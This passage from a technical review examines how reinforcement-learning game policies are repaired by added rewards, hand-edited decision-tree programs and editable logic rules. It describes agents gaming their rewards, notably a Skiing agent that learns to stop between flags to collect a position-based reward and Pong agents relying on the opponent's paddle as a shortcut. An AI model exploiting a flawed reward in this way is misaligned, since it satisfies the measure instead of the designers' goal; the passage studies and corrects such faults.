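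Besides receiving a different reward, the guided agent lost 10 of the 18 actions, including all eight that combine a punch with a direction. It could still punch, but only as a separate action. Having fewer ways to fight may have made climbing more attractive, and no published run uses the new reward with all 18 actions. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues report reproducing the results of the added rewards in Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing, but they give no scores for these runs, and two of them also worked on the original study.

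### Skiing: a repair with a fault of its own

In Skiing, the agent must go down a slope quickly and pass between pairs of flags. At every step the game deducts between 3 and 7 points for elapsed time. It gives the reward for the flags only at the end of the run, as one sum that depends on how many pairs the skier went through. This sum gives little information about which earlier turns were good, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Discounting makes the problem worse, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The neural agents and the unguided SCoBots both scored worse than random play.

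Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to each of the next two flags. The agent learned to ski to a spot between the flags and stop there.

A small example shows why this was a sensible response to the reward. It assumes that both distances are positive and that the reward penalizes their sum, as its purpose implies. If the flags are at horizontal positions 60 and 92, a skier at 76 is 16 pixels from each, so the sum is 32. At 70 the distances are 10 and 22, and the sum is still 32. At 50 they are 10 and 42, and the sum rises to 52. The penalty is therefore lowest anywhere between the flags, whether or not the skier is moving. Once the skier has passed them, the next pair counts instead, and the penalty rises if that pair is further to one side.

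The game's deduction for time probably did little to discourage stopping. A skier who stands still forever loses about 5 points per step, or 500 in total after discounting. If the finish is 500 steps away, skiing there to end the deductions saves only about 3 of those 500 points. A penalty slightly larger than that saving on the way to the next flags would cancel it.

The authors corrected the fault by adding a second term that rewards the skier's downhill speed, so an agent at rest now misses out on reward at every step. With both terms, the guided agents averaged −6,530. The authors describe this as reaching human scores, which slightly overstates the result, since the human-normalized score is about 83 and the results varied widely between runs. As in Kangaroo, the guided agents had also lost some of their concepts.

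The first Skiing reward used the right objects and the right relation, but it still produced an agent that was useless at skiing. It rewarded the agent for being in a certain place, and an agent can collect such a reward by staying there. The Kangaroo reward was for movement towards a place, so standing still earned nothing. The main text of the paper includes a version of the Skiing reward that also uses the change in distance from one step to the next, so a skier who stops between the flags gains nothing more from them. If the speed term had too large a weight, though, the best plan would be to race straight down and ignore the flags.

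Repairing a policy with a new reward can therefore introduce a new unintended behavior while removing the old one. In Skiing, the fault was obvious when watching the agent play. A reward that favored a new shortcut would be harder to notice, because the agent would still play well in the training game.

### Concepts from language models and learning

In all these repairs, a person had to know which relation or reward was missing. Kohler and colleagues say that identifying the features a task requires is difficult in general. Raman and colleagues' selection method does not solve this problem, because it chooses from a bank of concepts that someone has already filled. Researchers have therefore tried to automate part of the work with language models or learning algorithms.

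In an early example from *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues asked a language model to write a reward function for Seaquest that rewards agents for rescuing divers. Agents trained with it learned to collect the new reward. Their policies were ordinary neural networks that took only screen images as input, so a reward built from concepts does not require a policy that uses concepts.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) addresses how relations between objects are defined. Its agents use rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", but the meaning of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, the player must also be on the same floor as the ladder. In Seaquest, only horizontal position matters, and in Skiing, the relevant point is midway between two flags. In earlier systems, a person had to program each meaning.

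In GRAIL, a language model first writes a generic version of each relation as a short piece of Python code. The code takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the relation holds. The agent has its own version of the relation, a small neural network with the same inputs and output, and adjusts it during training. At each update the training program compares the two versions over a grid of possible offsets and penalizes any disagreement. In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

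L = L_policy + c · (1 − k · t/T) · L_align.

Here L_policy is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward. L_align measures the disagreement with the language model's version. The constant c sets how much this disagreement matters, t is the current training step out of T, and k sets how quickly the language model's influence fades. With k = 1, that influence reaches zero at the end of training.

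The penalty is there because reward alone does not determine what a concept means. According to the paper, an agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. A person who repairs a policy by deleting or editing a concept relies on the concept's name. If the learned meaning no longer matches that name, the edit may change something other than what the person intended.

Shindo and colleagues trained GRAIL in two stages. In the first, they removed all enemies from the games and rewarded only the main achievements, such as reaching the joey or rescuing six divers. In the second, they froze the relations, brought the enemies back and trained a neural policy to work alongside the rules. They report that GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with hand-written relations in the simplified games. In the full games, they found a trade-off between scoring highly and achieving the main goals.

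The GRAIL paper mentions the Pong shortcut as motivation but does not test whether GRAIL prevents or removes it. Its experiments used Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, and measured the return and the number of goals reached. GRAIL's design offers some protection, because a relation between the player and the ball takes only the offset between them as input and so cannot depend on the opponent's position. But the neural policy in the second stage receives the whole screen and could still learn the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues found that deep agents consistently relied on shortcuts whichever algorithm had trained them, so a test on altered games would be worth adding. This would be easy, since the GRAIL experiments already used the HackAtari software to remove the enemies.

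*Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a set of logical rules to predict what will happen next, without using a language model. A planning algorithm uses the rules to choose actions. When something happens that the rules did not predict, the agent constructs a new rule from a few templates, and invents new concepts if the existing ones are not enough. When a rule predicts a change that does not occur, the agent deletes the rule.

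The test was a small grid world in which the agent had to cross lava. After 23 steps the agent had settled on 43 logical clauses, 28 of which defined invented concepts. One of these concepts meant roughly "moving into lava" and appeared in the rule for dying. The agent first reached the goal on its second attempt, while a neural agent trained with PPO needed 129. The invented concepts have names such as p2 and p5, so a person must work out what each one means before editing anything.

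Crespo-Fernández and colleagues did not test shortcut removal either. Their agent repairs its own rules, but it deletes a rule only after the rule makes a false prediction. A rule based on a correlation that always holds during training makes no false predictions there, so the agent would keep it until the correlation stops holding.

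## Editing a decision-tree program by hand

Deleting a concept or adding a reward means training the agent again, which took hours per game in the SCoBot experiments. A tree program is quicker to repair because a person can edit a line and run the result immediately. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues tried this on three Atari games with INTERPRETER, their method for turning a neural policy into a short Python program. Only their Pong edit, which replaced one feature, concerns a shortcut. They also inserted a rule in Seaquest and split the program in two for Tennis.

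### From a neural policy to Python

INTERPRETER distils an oracle in much the same way as VIPER, with some changes that keep the tree small and readable:

1. Drop every feature that never changes during play, and merge actions that have the same effect.
2. Play 10,000 steps of the game, with the oracle in control in the first round and the latest tree in control after that.
3. Record which action the oracle would take in each of these states.
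4. Compute the difference between every pair of features and add these differences as new features.
5. Fit a tree with at most K leaves to all the states collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are ten trees, test them in the game and keep the best one.
7. Print that tree as nested if-else statements, merging branches that are redundant.

A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests and 2K − 1 nodes, so a program of about 16 nodes has 7 tests. The whole process takes a few minutes on a laptop processor, mostly spent playing the game.

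Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpreter*, the software's documentation, that an oblique test can in general be a weighted sum of many features. INTERPRETER only allows one feature minus another, which is easier to read. But it forms these differences from all pairs of features, including pairs that make little sense. For example, the published Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. It is hard to see what a person could learn from that number or how they would edit the line.

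Dropping constant features also has a drawback. In ordinary Pong the paddles never move sideways, so the program does not receive their horizontal positions. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer collection of modifiable Atari games, includes Pong variants that shift either paddle sideways. The program could not detect this shift.

### The published Pong program

The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues printed scores 15.5, about a point less than the neural agents in the SCoBot study. It has six if-statements, one of which combines two comparisons. In the table below, d stands for Player.y − Ball.y. Since y increases down the screen, d is large when the paddle is below the ball. The positions are normalised, so the numbers are not in pixels.

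| Paddle relative to ball | Ball's horizontal position | Last condition | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −0.59 | Ball.x ≤ −0.61 | none | up |
| d ≤ −0.59 | Ball.x > −0.61 | d ≤ −0.81 | down |
| d ≤ −0.59 | Ball.x > −0.61 | d > −0.81 | stay |
| d > −0.59 | Ball.x ≤ 0.05 | Enemy.y ≤ 0.25 | down |
| d > −0.59 | Ball.x ≤ 0.05 | Enemy.y > 0.25 | up |
| d > −0.59 | Ball.x > 0.05 | Ball.x − Ball.y > −0.20 and d > −0.43 | up |
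| d > −0.59 | Ball.x > 0.05 | otherwise | stay |

The opponent's height appears in a single test, which the program reaches only if the ball's horizontal position is 0.05 or less. The opponent plays on the left and the agent on the right. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), which has a language model rewrite a different Pong program, puts the opponent's paddle at x = 16 pixels, so low values of x are on the opponent's side and 0.05 is probably close to the middle of the court. The program therefore uses the opponent's height only while the ball is far from the agent.

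On the agent's side, the program follows the ball. It moves the paddle down if d is −0.81 or less, and up if d is above −0.43 and the ball also meets the extra condition in the table. Kohler and colleagues computed how much each feature contributes to the decisions of their 16-node programs, and in Pong the vertical distance between paddle and ball contributed most. Someone who looked only at that ranking would conclude that the program was sound, but the shortcut is visible only in the program's text.

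### Replacing the opponent with the ball

In an invented example state, the ball is on the opponent's side, at horizontal position −0.3 and height 0.6, and is travelling towards the agent. The agent's paddle is at 0.9, which is lower on the screen, so d is 0.3. The first test sends the program to the lower half of the table, and the test on Ball.x sends it to the line about the opponent.

In the original game the opponent keeps following the ball, so its height might be 0.55. That is more than 0.25, so the paddle moves up towards the ball. In LazyEnemy, the variant in which the opponent stands still after its shot, the opponent stays where it hit the ball, say at 0.0. That is less than 0.25, so the paddle moves down, although the ball and the paddle are where they were before.

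Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y in this line and left the threshold at 0.25. The ball's height is 0.6 in both games, so the edited program moves the paddle up in both:

| Program | Original game, opponent at 0.55 | LazyEnemy, opponent at 0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | up | down |
| After the edit | up | up |

This line moves the paddle down when the opponent is in the upper part of the court. This differs from the usual account of the Pong shortcut, in which the agent lines up its paddle with the opponent's. For example, when the ball and the opponent are both at −0.5 and the agent's paddle is at 0, the program moves the paddle away from both. The program seems to use the opponent's height as a stand-in for the ball's when choosing where to wait while the ball is far away. The edited program makes the same move in this state because the edit changes only the cue that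 the rule uses.

The fault is also narrower than the one in the SCoBot. In LazyEnemy, the old test fails only if the ball has crossed the 0.25 line since the opponent hit it. Once the ball passes the middle of the court, the program uses only the ball and its own paddle. A frozen opponent therefore leaves the agent badly positioned for the second half of the ball's flight, which can still lose a point because the paddle takes time to cross the court.

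Kohler and colleagues report that the edited program performs as well as before on the original game and avoids the drop on LazyEnemy. They show the returns only in a chart, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Unlike the SCoBot repair by Delfosse and colleagues, the edit changed one word and required no training.

However, the edit repairs only the program. The oracle still has whatever dependence on the opponent it had before, so a second distillation from its actions could bring the old line back.

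LazyEnemy also tests only part of the edited line. The program refers to the opponent whichever way the ball is moving, but the opponent freezes only while the ball is coming towards the agent. *JAXtari* lists a variant with random opponent movement, which would break the link the whole time and so test this edit more thoroughly. The agent would have to be compared with one trained on that variant, though, because a randomly moving opponent is probably easier to beat.

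### When the old threshold still fits

The edit kept the number 0.25, which the fitting algorithm had chosen for the opponent's height. Nothing guarantees that a threshold for one feature also suits another. Suppose that in training the two heights are related by

Ball.y ≈ a · Enemy.y + b,

with a positive. Then the test Enemy.y ≤ c corresponds to Ball.y ≤ a · c + b. The old threshold carries over unchanged only if a · c + b is close to c, for instance because a is near 1 and b is near 0. If a is negative, the inequality has to be reversed as well.

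Replacing one feature with another that is highly correlated with it may also require changing the threshold, because correlation stays the same when either feature is rescaled or shifted. For example, a program might store the opponent's vertical position as a fraction, from 0 at the top of the court to 1 at the bottom, and the ball's in pixels, from 30 to 190. The two could be perfectly correlated, but "Ball.y ≤ 0.25" would never be true, so the edited line would always send the paddle up. The correct threshold would be 30 + 0.25 × 160, or 70.

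Normalisation probably solved this problem in the published program. Kohler and colleagues do not give the formula, but their Seaquest program tests whether a difference between two features is below −3.89, which would be impossible if both features lay between −1 and 1. The software most likely standardised each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If two features have an exact linear relation with positive a, standardising them makes them identical, so any threshold for one works unchanged for the other.

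With a correlation r slightly below 1, the typical gap between two standardised features is

√(2 · (1 − r)).

This is about 0.09 for the 99.6% that Delfosse and colleagues measured during random play. The old and new tests then disagree only when the heights are close to 0.25, which happens in 2 or 3 states out of 100 by a rough calculation. The edited program was therefore almost certain to do as well as the old one on the original game, so the evidence that the edit helped comes from LazyEnemy.

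Standardising makes the program harder to read. If the heights of the paddle and the ball have different averages or spreads, a difference of zero between their standardised heights does not mean that they are level on the screen. Anyone writing a new test, rather than reusing an old threshold, would first have to convert the numbers back to pixels.

Programs whose tests combine several features are harder to edit this way. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes readable policies for scheduling jobs, where one condition can add up five features with weights such as 1.20 and −1.84. Someone who replaces one of those features also has to find a weight for the new one.

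The substitution also assumes that the program used the opponent's height only as a proxy for the ball's. If a line used the opponent's height to aim away from the opponent, replacing it with the ball's height would destroy a sensible tactic. The damage would be hard to notice in the original game, where the two heights agree closely, but it would appear against an opponent that moved differently.

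### Seaquest: a rule placed above all the others

Kohler and colleagues added a line to the top of a 32-node program to make the Seaquest submarine bring its divers to the surface. The line returns "UP" whenever diver_0.x is greater than 0. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original. The edit corrects behavior caused by an ill-defined reward rather than by a shortcut.

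The condition is ambiguous. Read literally, it tests the horizontal position of a diver, and with standardised positions a value above 0 would mean only that the diver is further right than average. It may instead test whether the object is present, because an absent object usually has position 0 in the raw game data. The effect of that test would depend on which object diver_0 is. If it were a diver still swimming in the sea, the submarine would rise whenever a diver appeared and would often miss it. The edit makes most sense if diver_0 is the icon that the game displays for a diver already on board. The 98.5% result supports this reading, but the printed line does not confirm it, and elsewhere the program uses the name Diver_1, with a capital letter, for what seems to be a swimming diver.

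Because the new line comes first, the program skips everything below it whenever the condition holds. The original program fires in nearly all of its moves, but with a diver on board, the edited submarine goes straight up without firing or steering around sharks. It also does not wait to pick up a second diver, so it will rarely earn the game's bonus for surfacing with six.

The paper's text does not report the game score after the edit. The score may have fallen, since the game awards points for killing enemies and the submarine now spends part of its time not shooting. It may also have risen, because surfacing refills the oxygen supply and could keep the submarine alive longer. The measure the paper does report is easy to satisfy, because a game with one early rescue counts the same as a game with ten.

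A person can insert a rule without understanding the rest of the program. This is useful in Seaquest, where several of the tests compare heights with horizontal positions. The Pong edit, by contrast, required someone to find the faulty line and work out what it was for.

### Tennis: two programs in place of one

Tennis resembles Pong, but the players can also move towards and away from the net. Programs of up to 64 nodes could not match the oracle. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the oracle uses one strategy when the agent is above the net on the screen and another when it is below. They distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a short program that chooses between them by testing whether Player.y − Enemy.y is greater than 0. The combination scored higher than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

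This edit repaired a lack of capacity rather than a misdirected behavior, because the single program imitated the oracle too poorly. Little of the improvement comes from extra size, though. Two 32-node programs joined by one test amount to about 65 nodes, and the joining test is a difference that INTERPRETER could have chosen by itself. The fitting algorithm, CART, greedily picks the test that best separates the oracle's actions at each point, without considering which later tests it makes possible. Splitting the court in two may not help much until further down the tree, but a person who understands the game can see that it is worth doing. Distilling the two halves separately may also have given each program more relevant examples, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

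### Do people find these programs easy to correct?

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four policies for Pong: polynomial equations from a method called INSIGHT, a SCoBot's list of rules, a logic policy from a method called NUDGE, and INTERPRETER's Python program. They scored each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could tell which features mattered (explainability), how well they could follow the decision (interpretability), how far they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. The Python program scored highest, with NUDGE second on explainability, interpretability and trust.

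The participants rated how easy the policies would be to correct without trying to correct any, and the instructions told them that they did not have to read the policies carefully. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a policy's form from that of its length. The Python program fits in a few lines, while the SCoBot's rules, which come from the early version of that method, fill most of two pages. The Python program labelled its moves UP and DOWN, but readers of the SCoBot's rules had to remember that LEFT meant down.

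The Python program in the study was unedited and still contained the shortcut, a test on the opponent's height. Participants gave this program the highest marks for trust, which the questionnaire explained as being able to check that the policy acts for the correct reasons, but nobody asked them to look for the shortcut. It would have been easy to tell half of them that the agent fails when the opponent stands still, and then count how many found the line and how many wrote a working replacement.

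In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking game with an AI teammate. Some could see the teammate's decision tree between rounds and change it through a graphical interface. Teams that could edit the tree did better than teams that could only read it. Teams whose AI used an ordinary neural policy did better still, but every approach scored below a simple hand-written strategy for collaborating.

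The conditions of that study made editing easier. The trees tested yes-or-no features, such as what each player was holding, and the actions were whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, so no one had to choose a numerical threshold. The software also removed branches that the program could never reach. The participants were adapting a teammate to their own way of playing, and it is easier to tell by watching whether a teammate suits you than whether a policy relies on the wrong cue.

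Later research has mostly measured how readable a policy is, not how well people can repair it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose evaluating policies without human participants, because studies with participants are expensive. They translate different kinds of policy into a common programming language and compare how much time and memory each takes to run. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures readability by counting leaves. It cuts branches from distilled trees and finds that a tree can be simplified somewhat before the return begins to fall. The paper acknowledges that leaf counts are only a proxy for what people understand.

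These measures are relevant to editing because a larger program gives a person more places to search and more thresholds to check. But they miss some of what makes editing hard. The Pong line about the opponent and the Seaquest line that subtracts a horizontal position from a height would take about the same time to run and count for the same number of leaves, but only the Pong line suggests a repair.

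Two studies of other readable Atari policies, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), gave people a harder task than rating. Participants saw a game state and the policy, and had to predict the agent's action. This tests whether they can follow a policy, which is necessary for editing it, but not whether they can tell a good reason for an action from a bad one. In the invented Pong state above, a participant could correctly predict "up" from the opponent's height without considering why the opponent matters.

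### Checking an edit before accepting it

The Pong and Seaquest edits also differ in how thoroughly the authors checked them for side effects. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Kintsugi*, turn such checks into a fixed procedure. Their policies are collections of small entries such as conditions, rules and recovery steps, mainly for household tasks, online shopping and crafting in text-based simulations. Between runs, a language model reads the record of a failure and proposes a change to one entry. The system accepts the change only if it meets two requirements:

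- Performance on the cases that the edit targets must improve. If it stays the same, some measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions, must improve instead.
- Performance on a set of protected cases must not get worse.

For Pong, the targeted case would be LazyEnemy and the protected case would be the original game. Kohler and colleagues report results for both, and their edit would pass if the small differences between test games are treated as noise. For Seaquest, the target would be saving a diver, and a cautious designer would also protect the game score. The published text includes only the result for saving a diver.

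An example from Cao and colleagues also shows how to make an inserted rule less disruptive by narrowing when it applies. Their agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet. The new rule makes it open the cabinet, but only if the task is to deposit something, the agent is holding the right object and has reached the right place, and the cabinet is closed. The Seaquest rule has only one condition, so it takes over whenever a diver is on board. A version that also checked whether a shark was nearby, or how many divers had been collected, would have left more of the original program in use.

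Cao and colleagues report that their finished policies solved all 134 unseen household tasks in one benchmark without using the language model during play. The failures they describe are missing steps and unmet conditions, which show up during training, whereas the Pong shortcut does not. Someone would first have to run the policy on a variant of the game to find it.

A neural network policy, unlike a decision-tree program, has no line to edit. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) gave seven copies of the language model Claude Opus one faulty robot task each, with tools for calculating direct changes to the network's weights. One of the seven found a change that passed the final test. It altered 1,024 numbers and raised the robot's successes from 11 to 27 out of 64, fixing 22 failed attempts and breaking 6 that had worked. In a further attempt on a stacking task, an edit removed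 the wrong decision it was aimed at, but the robot still lacked the skill to place the object.

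## Editing logic rules

A logic policy also has lines that a person can rewrite. In a tree program, each state leads along one path to one action, but the rules of a logic policy are separate statements, so several or none may apply in a given state. Some systems choose an action by weighting the rules, while others require the rules to single out one action on their own. The same edit can have quite different effects in these two kinds of system.

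### How weighted rules choose an action

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced, uses weighted rules. One of its rules comes from GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door. It makes the agent jump if object 1 is the agent, object 2 is an enemy, and the two are close together. Each condition has a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The policy then picks an action in four steps:

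1. Multiply the values of a rule's conditions. With values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the jump rule gets 0.144. If several objects could play the same role, the result is roughly the largest of the products.
2. Multiply the result by the rule's weight. The weights come from lists that each cover all the candidate rules and add up to 1.
3. Combine the rules that name the same action into one score for that action.
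4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and draw an action.

The third step uses the formula

score(a) = γ · log Σ exp(vᵢ / γ),

where the vᵢ are the values of the rules for action a, and γ is a small positive number. The score is close to the largest of the values. With γ = 0.1, for example, two rules with values of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score just above 0.80, so the weaker one hardly matters.

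The policy depends on the rules' weights as well as the rules themselves. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, the NUDGE agent averaged 5.66. When Delfosse and colleagues kept its rules but set every weight to 1, the average fell to 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who inserts a new rule must therefore also choose its weight, which is hard to infer from the text of the rules.

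Rule names can also mislead an editor. In 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that should eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. The published policy has a rule called "up to eat", with a weight of 0.601, and a rule called "down to dodge", with a weight of 0.445. Both apply when the other fish is bigger than the agent and to its left. The names were added by hand to make the rules easier to read and play no part in the computation. Someone who deleted "up to eat" to stop the agent from chasing food would instead make it more likely to swim down when a bigger fish is on its left.

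### Swapping one condition

In the NUDGE study, Delfosse and colleagues edited a trained policy to play 3Fishes-C, a variation in which all the fish are the same size and the agent should eat green fish and dodge red ones. They replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" and ran the policy without further training. It averaged 3.26, compared with −0.37 for a neural agent trained on the original game and −0.64 for random play.

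The neural agent had no information that colour now mattered, so its score is weak evidence of how well it had learned the original game. But the comparison shows that a person could add this information to the logic policy in a few words.

Replacing "is bigger than" with "same colour" in every rule would make the agent dodge the fish it should eat. The order of the fish matters for "is bigger than" but not for "same colour". Because the agent is green, a rule for eating needs "same colour" and a rule for dodging needs "different colour".

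### A network that converts into rules

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a small network that they can convert into strict rules without weights, and convert back. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing any logical statement as an "or" of several "ands". The network has one layer of "and" nodes followed by one "or" node for each action. Each node computes

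ŷ = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ · (max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|).

The inputs xᵢ range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), the wᵢ are learned weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A positive result counts as true. The constant δ is 1 for an "and" node and −1 for an "or" node.

Suppose a node has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. As an "and" node it has β = 6 − 12 = −6, so the sum inside the tanh is 6 if both inputs are true and −6 if one is false. As an "or" node it has β = 6, so one true input is enough to make the sum 6, and two false inputs make it −6. Training starts with δ at a tenth of its full size and increases it gradually, because the model may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start.

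After training, the weights can be any numbers. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same state, Baugh and colleagues turn the network into rules as follows:

1. Remove every connection that the agent can lose without changing its sequence of actions.
2. Choose a threshold. Set weights smaller than the threshold to 0 and all others to 6 or −6, keeping their signs.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
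4. Write each "and" node as a rule. A weight of 6 means that the condition must be true, −6 that it must be false, and 0 that it does not appear.

The first step is called pruning, here in the sense of shrinking a network. The number 6 was chosen because tanh(6) is almost exactly 1.

The last step also works in reverse, so a person can write a rule and read off the weights. The rule and the node always agree when the inputs are strictly true or false. If k of the rule's conditions fail, the sum inside the tanh is

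6 · (1 − 2k).

This value is 6 when every condition holds and −6 or less if any fails. Going back to a network is worthwhile mainly because it is faster. In the test environment, an episode took about 25 milliseconds with the logic program and less than 4 with the network.

### One edit, from rule to weights

That environment is Door Corridor, a small grid in which the agent must turn right, open three doors one after another and step onto a goal square. It sees a 3×3 patch of the grid in front of it. A neural encoder turns this view into true-or-false quantities called invented predicates, with names such as a2 and a5. One trained agent produced three rules:

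- Turn right if a5 and a8.
- Go forward if a2.
- Toggle if a3.

Toggling opens a door, and a3 means that there is a closed door one step ahead. In a variant called Door Corridor-T, the agent must stop in front of the goal and toggle it instead of stepping onto it. Baugh and colleagues left the rule for turning right alone and edited the others:

- Go forward if a2 and not a1.
- Toggle if a3.
- Toggle if a1 and a12 and not a3.

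Judging by its place in the rules, a1 is probably true when the agent is facing the goal. The node formula gives the following weights:

| Node | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "And" node for going forward | a2: 6; β = 0 | a1: −6, a2: 6; β = −6 |
| New "and" node for toggling | – | a1: 6, a3: −6, a12: 6; β = −12 |
| "Or" node for toggling | One input with weight 6; β = 0 | Two inputs with weight 6; β = 6 |

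In the corridor, a2 is true and a1 is false whenever the agent should move forward. The sum for going forward is then 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the agent moves as before. In front of the goal, a1 becomes true, and the sum drops to −6 + 6 − 6 = −6. If a12 is also true and a3 is false, the new toggle node has a sum of 6 + 6 + 6 − 12 = 6, and the agent toggles the goal.

The edit needs both changes. The original agent stepped forward onto the goal from this position, so a2 must be true there. If the edit only added the toggle rule, the forward and toggle actions would both be true, but the program requires exactly one action.

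A second edit handled the other variant, in which the agent has to step onto the goal and toggle it from there. The edited rules and the networks built from them finished both variants in the minimum number of steps, 8 and 9, without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor did not finish either variant within the step limit.

This experiment adapts a policy to a new task. The original agent had no fault to repair, and the authors knew exactly how the goal had changed. When an agent relies on a shortcut, the task stays the same, and someone has to work out which condition is wrong. The test is also easy because the corridor's layout never changes and the edited policy has to choose correctly in only eight or nine positions.

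### When the conversion changes the policy

Of the 32 agents trained on Door Corridor, six never learned to finish within the step limit, and 25 of the other 26 were successfully converted into logic programs. Most of the failures therefore occurred in training, but the one failed conversion shows a weakness of the method.

In that agent, the "or" node for toggling had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state their values were −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. The node's β was 2.05, so the sum was

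1.29 · (−0.51) + 0.76 · 0.92 + 4.33 · (−0.78) + 2.05 ≈ −1.3,

and toggling was false. The only input in favor of toggling had the smallest weight. The conversion rounded the inputs to −1, 1 and −1 and set all three weights to 6, which made β equal to 12. The sum became 6 · (−1 + 1 − 1) + 12 = 6, so toggling was now true. Turning right was already true in this state, which left the agent with two actions at once.

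A higher threshold would have set the weight of 0.76 to 0 and removed the conflict in this state. But the method applies the same threshold to both layers, and one of the other inputs to this node came from an "and" node whose only weight was 0.56. Any threshold high enough to remove the 0.76 weight would also have removed the 0.56 weight.

"And" nodes can change in a similar way. In an example from Baugh and colleagues, an "and" node has weights of 3, 1 and 1. If only the second input is false, the sum is 3 − 1 + 1 + (3 − 5) = 1, so the node counts as true despite the failed condition. With all the weights set to 6, the same inputs give −6, so the node counts as false. The trained network gives some conditions more weight than others, which strict rules cannot express. A stricter formula for β avoids the discrepancy, but Baugh and colleagues found it harder to train with.

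The conversion also reduced performance in blackjack, where even the best play loses on average. The average return per hand fell from −0.068 for the network to −0.099 for the extracted rules. The rules differed from a textbook strategy in about 28% of states, compared with 21% for the network. Because these rules attach probabilities to actions, and the translation back into a network covers only strict rules, an edited blackjack program would have to run as a logic program, which took about two seconds per hand.

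The blackjack program was also too long to edit comfortably, with 37 rules that define conditions and 201 lines of action probabilities. In Taxi, the agent's only input is a number that encodes the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, and single rules listed dozens of excluded state numbers. These agents had no layer of meaningful concepts, so their rules were as hard to read as the quantities in them.

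### Deleting a rule

In a policy with weighted rules, deleting one rule gives the others more influence. The jump rule in GetOut has a weight of 0.574 in its list. If an editor removes it from the candidates, the remaining weights, which total 0.426, are scaled up to add to 1, so each becomes about 2.3 times as large. Those weights may belong to rules for walking left or right, so the agent may behave differently even in states where the jump rule never applied. An editor can avoid this by fixing the rule's value at 0 and leaving the weights unchanged.

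Whichever method the editor uses, the weighted policy always produces an action, because its last step turns any set of scores into probabilities. If no rule applies and all the scores are equal, the agent picks an action at random. Deleting a rule may therefore leave states where no rule applies without anyone noticing, since the agent keeps moving.

Strict rules fail more visibly. If someone deletes the rule "toggle if a3" from the original Door Corridor program, the agent reaches a closed door and has no action. A change to a condition can have the same effect. In another of the authors' environments, a short corridor, moving right takes the agent left on square 1. The agent learned two rules:

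- Go left if on square 1.
- Go right if not on square 1.

Suppose the special square moves to square 2 and an editor changes only the first rule. Both actions are now true on square 2, and neither is true on square 1. Every edit to strict rules therefore needs a check that exactly one action is true in each state. A computer can do this, at least for small programs. The Door Corridor encoder's 16 outputs form 65,536 combinations, which a computer could check quickly, although many of those it flagged would never occur in the game.

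When repairing a policy, a visible gap is better than a hidden one. Someone who deletes a strict rule that relies on a shortcut will immediately see which states depended on that rule.

### A repair that remains untested

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report editing a logic policy to remove a known shortcut. The edits by Baugh and colleagues and the earlier one in 3Fishes-C all adapt a sound policy to a changed task. The closest evidence is still the 2024 edit of the Pong tree program.

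NUDGE's rule search suggests how such a repair might work in Pong. The search starts with very simple rules and adds one condition at a time. After each round, it keeps the rules whose actions best match those of a trained neural agent. If the neural agent follows the opponent's paddle, a rule such as "move up if the opponent is above the player" will score well. The same rule with the ball in place of the opponent will also score well, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at similar heights. Both rules may end up among the candidates.

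In that case, deleting the opponent rule would shift weight to the other rules, including the one about the ball, and the policy might work without retraining. However, NUDGE can discard rules with low weights after training to make the policy shorter. If it had discarded the ball rule as redundant, the editor would have to write it again and guess its weight. It would be safer to keep the discarded rules until someone has checked the policy for shortcuts.

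The Door Corridor rules may also contain a shortcut. The agent goes forward if a2 is true, and Baugh and colleagues suggest that a2 means there is a wall in the top right corner of the agent's view. The wall is probably a proxy for a clear path, because a closed door hides the squares behind it, so the agent sees the wall only when nothing blocks its way. The rule could fail in a corridor with different walls. This is a guess based on one possible definition of a2, and Baugh and colleagues did not test the agent in a different layout.

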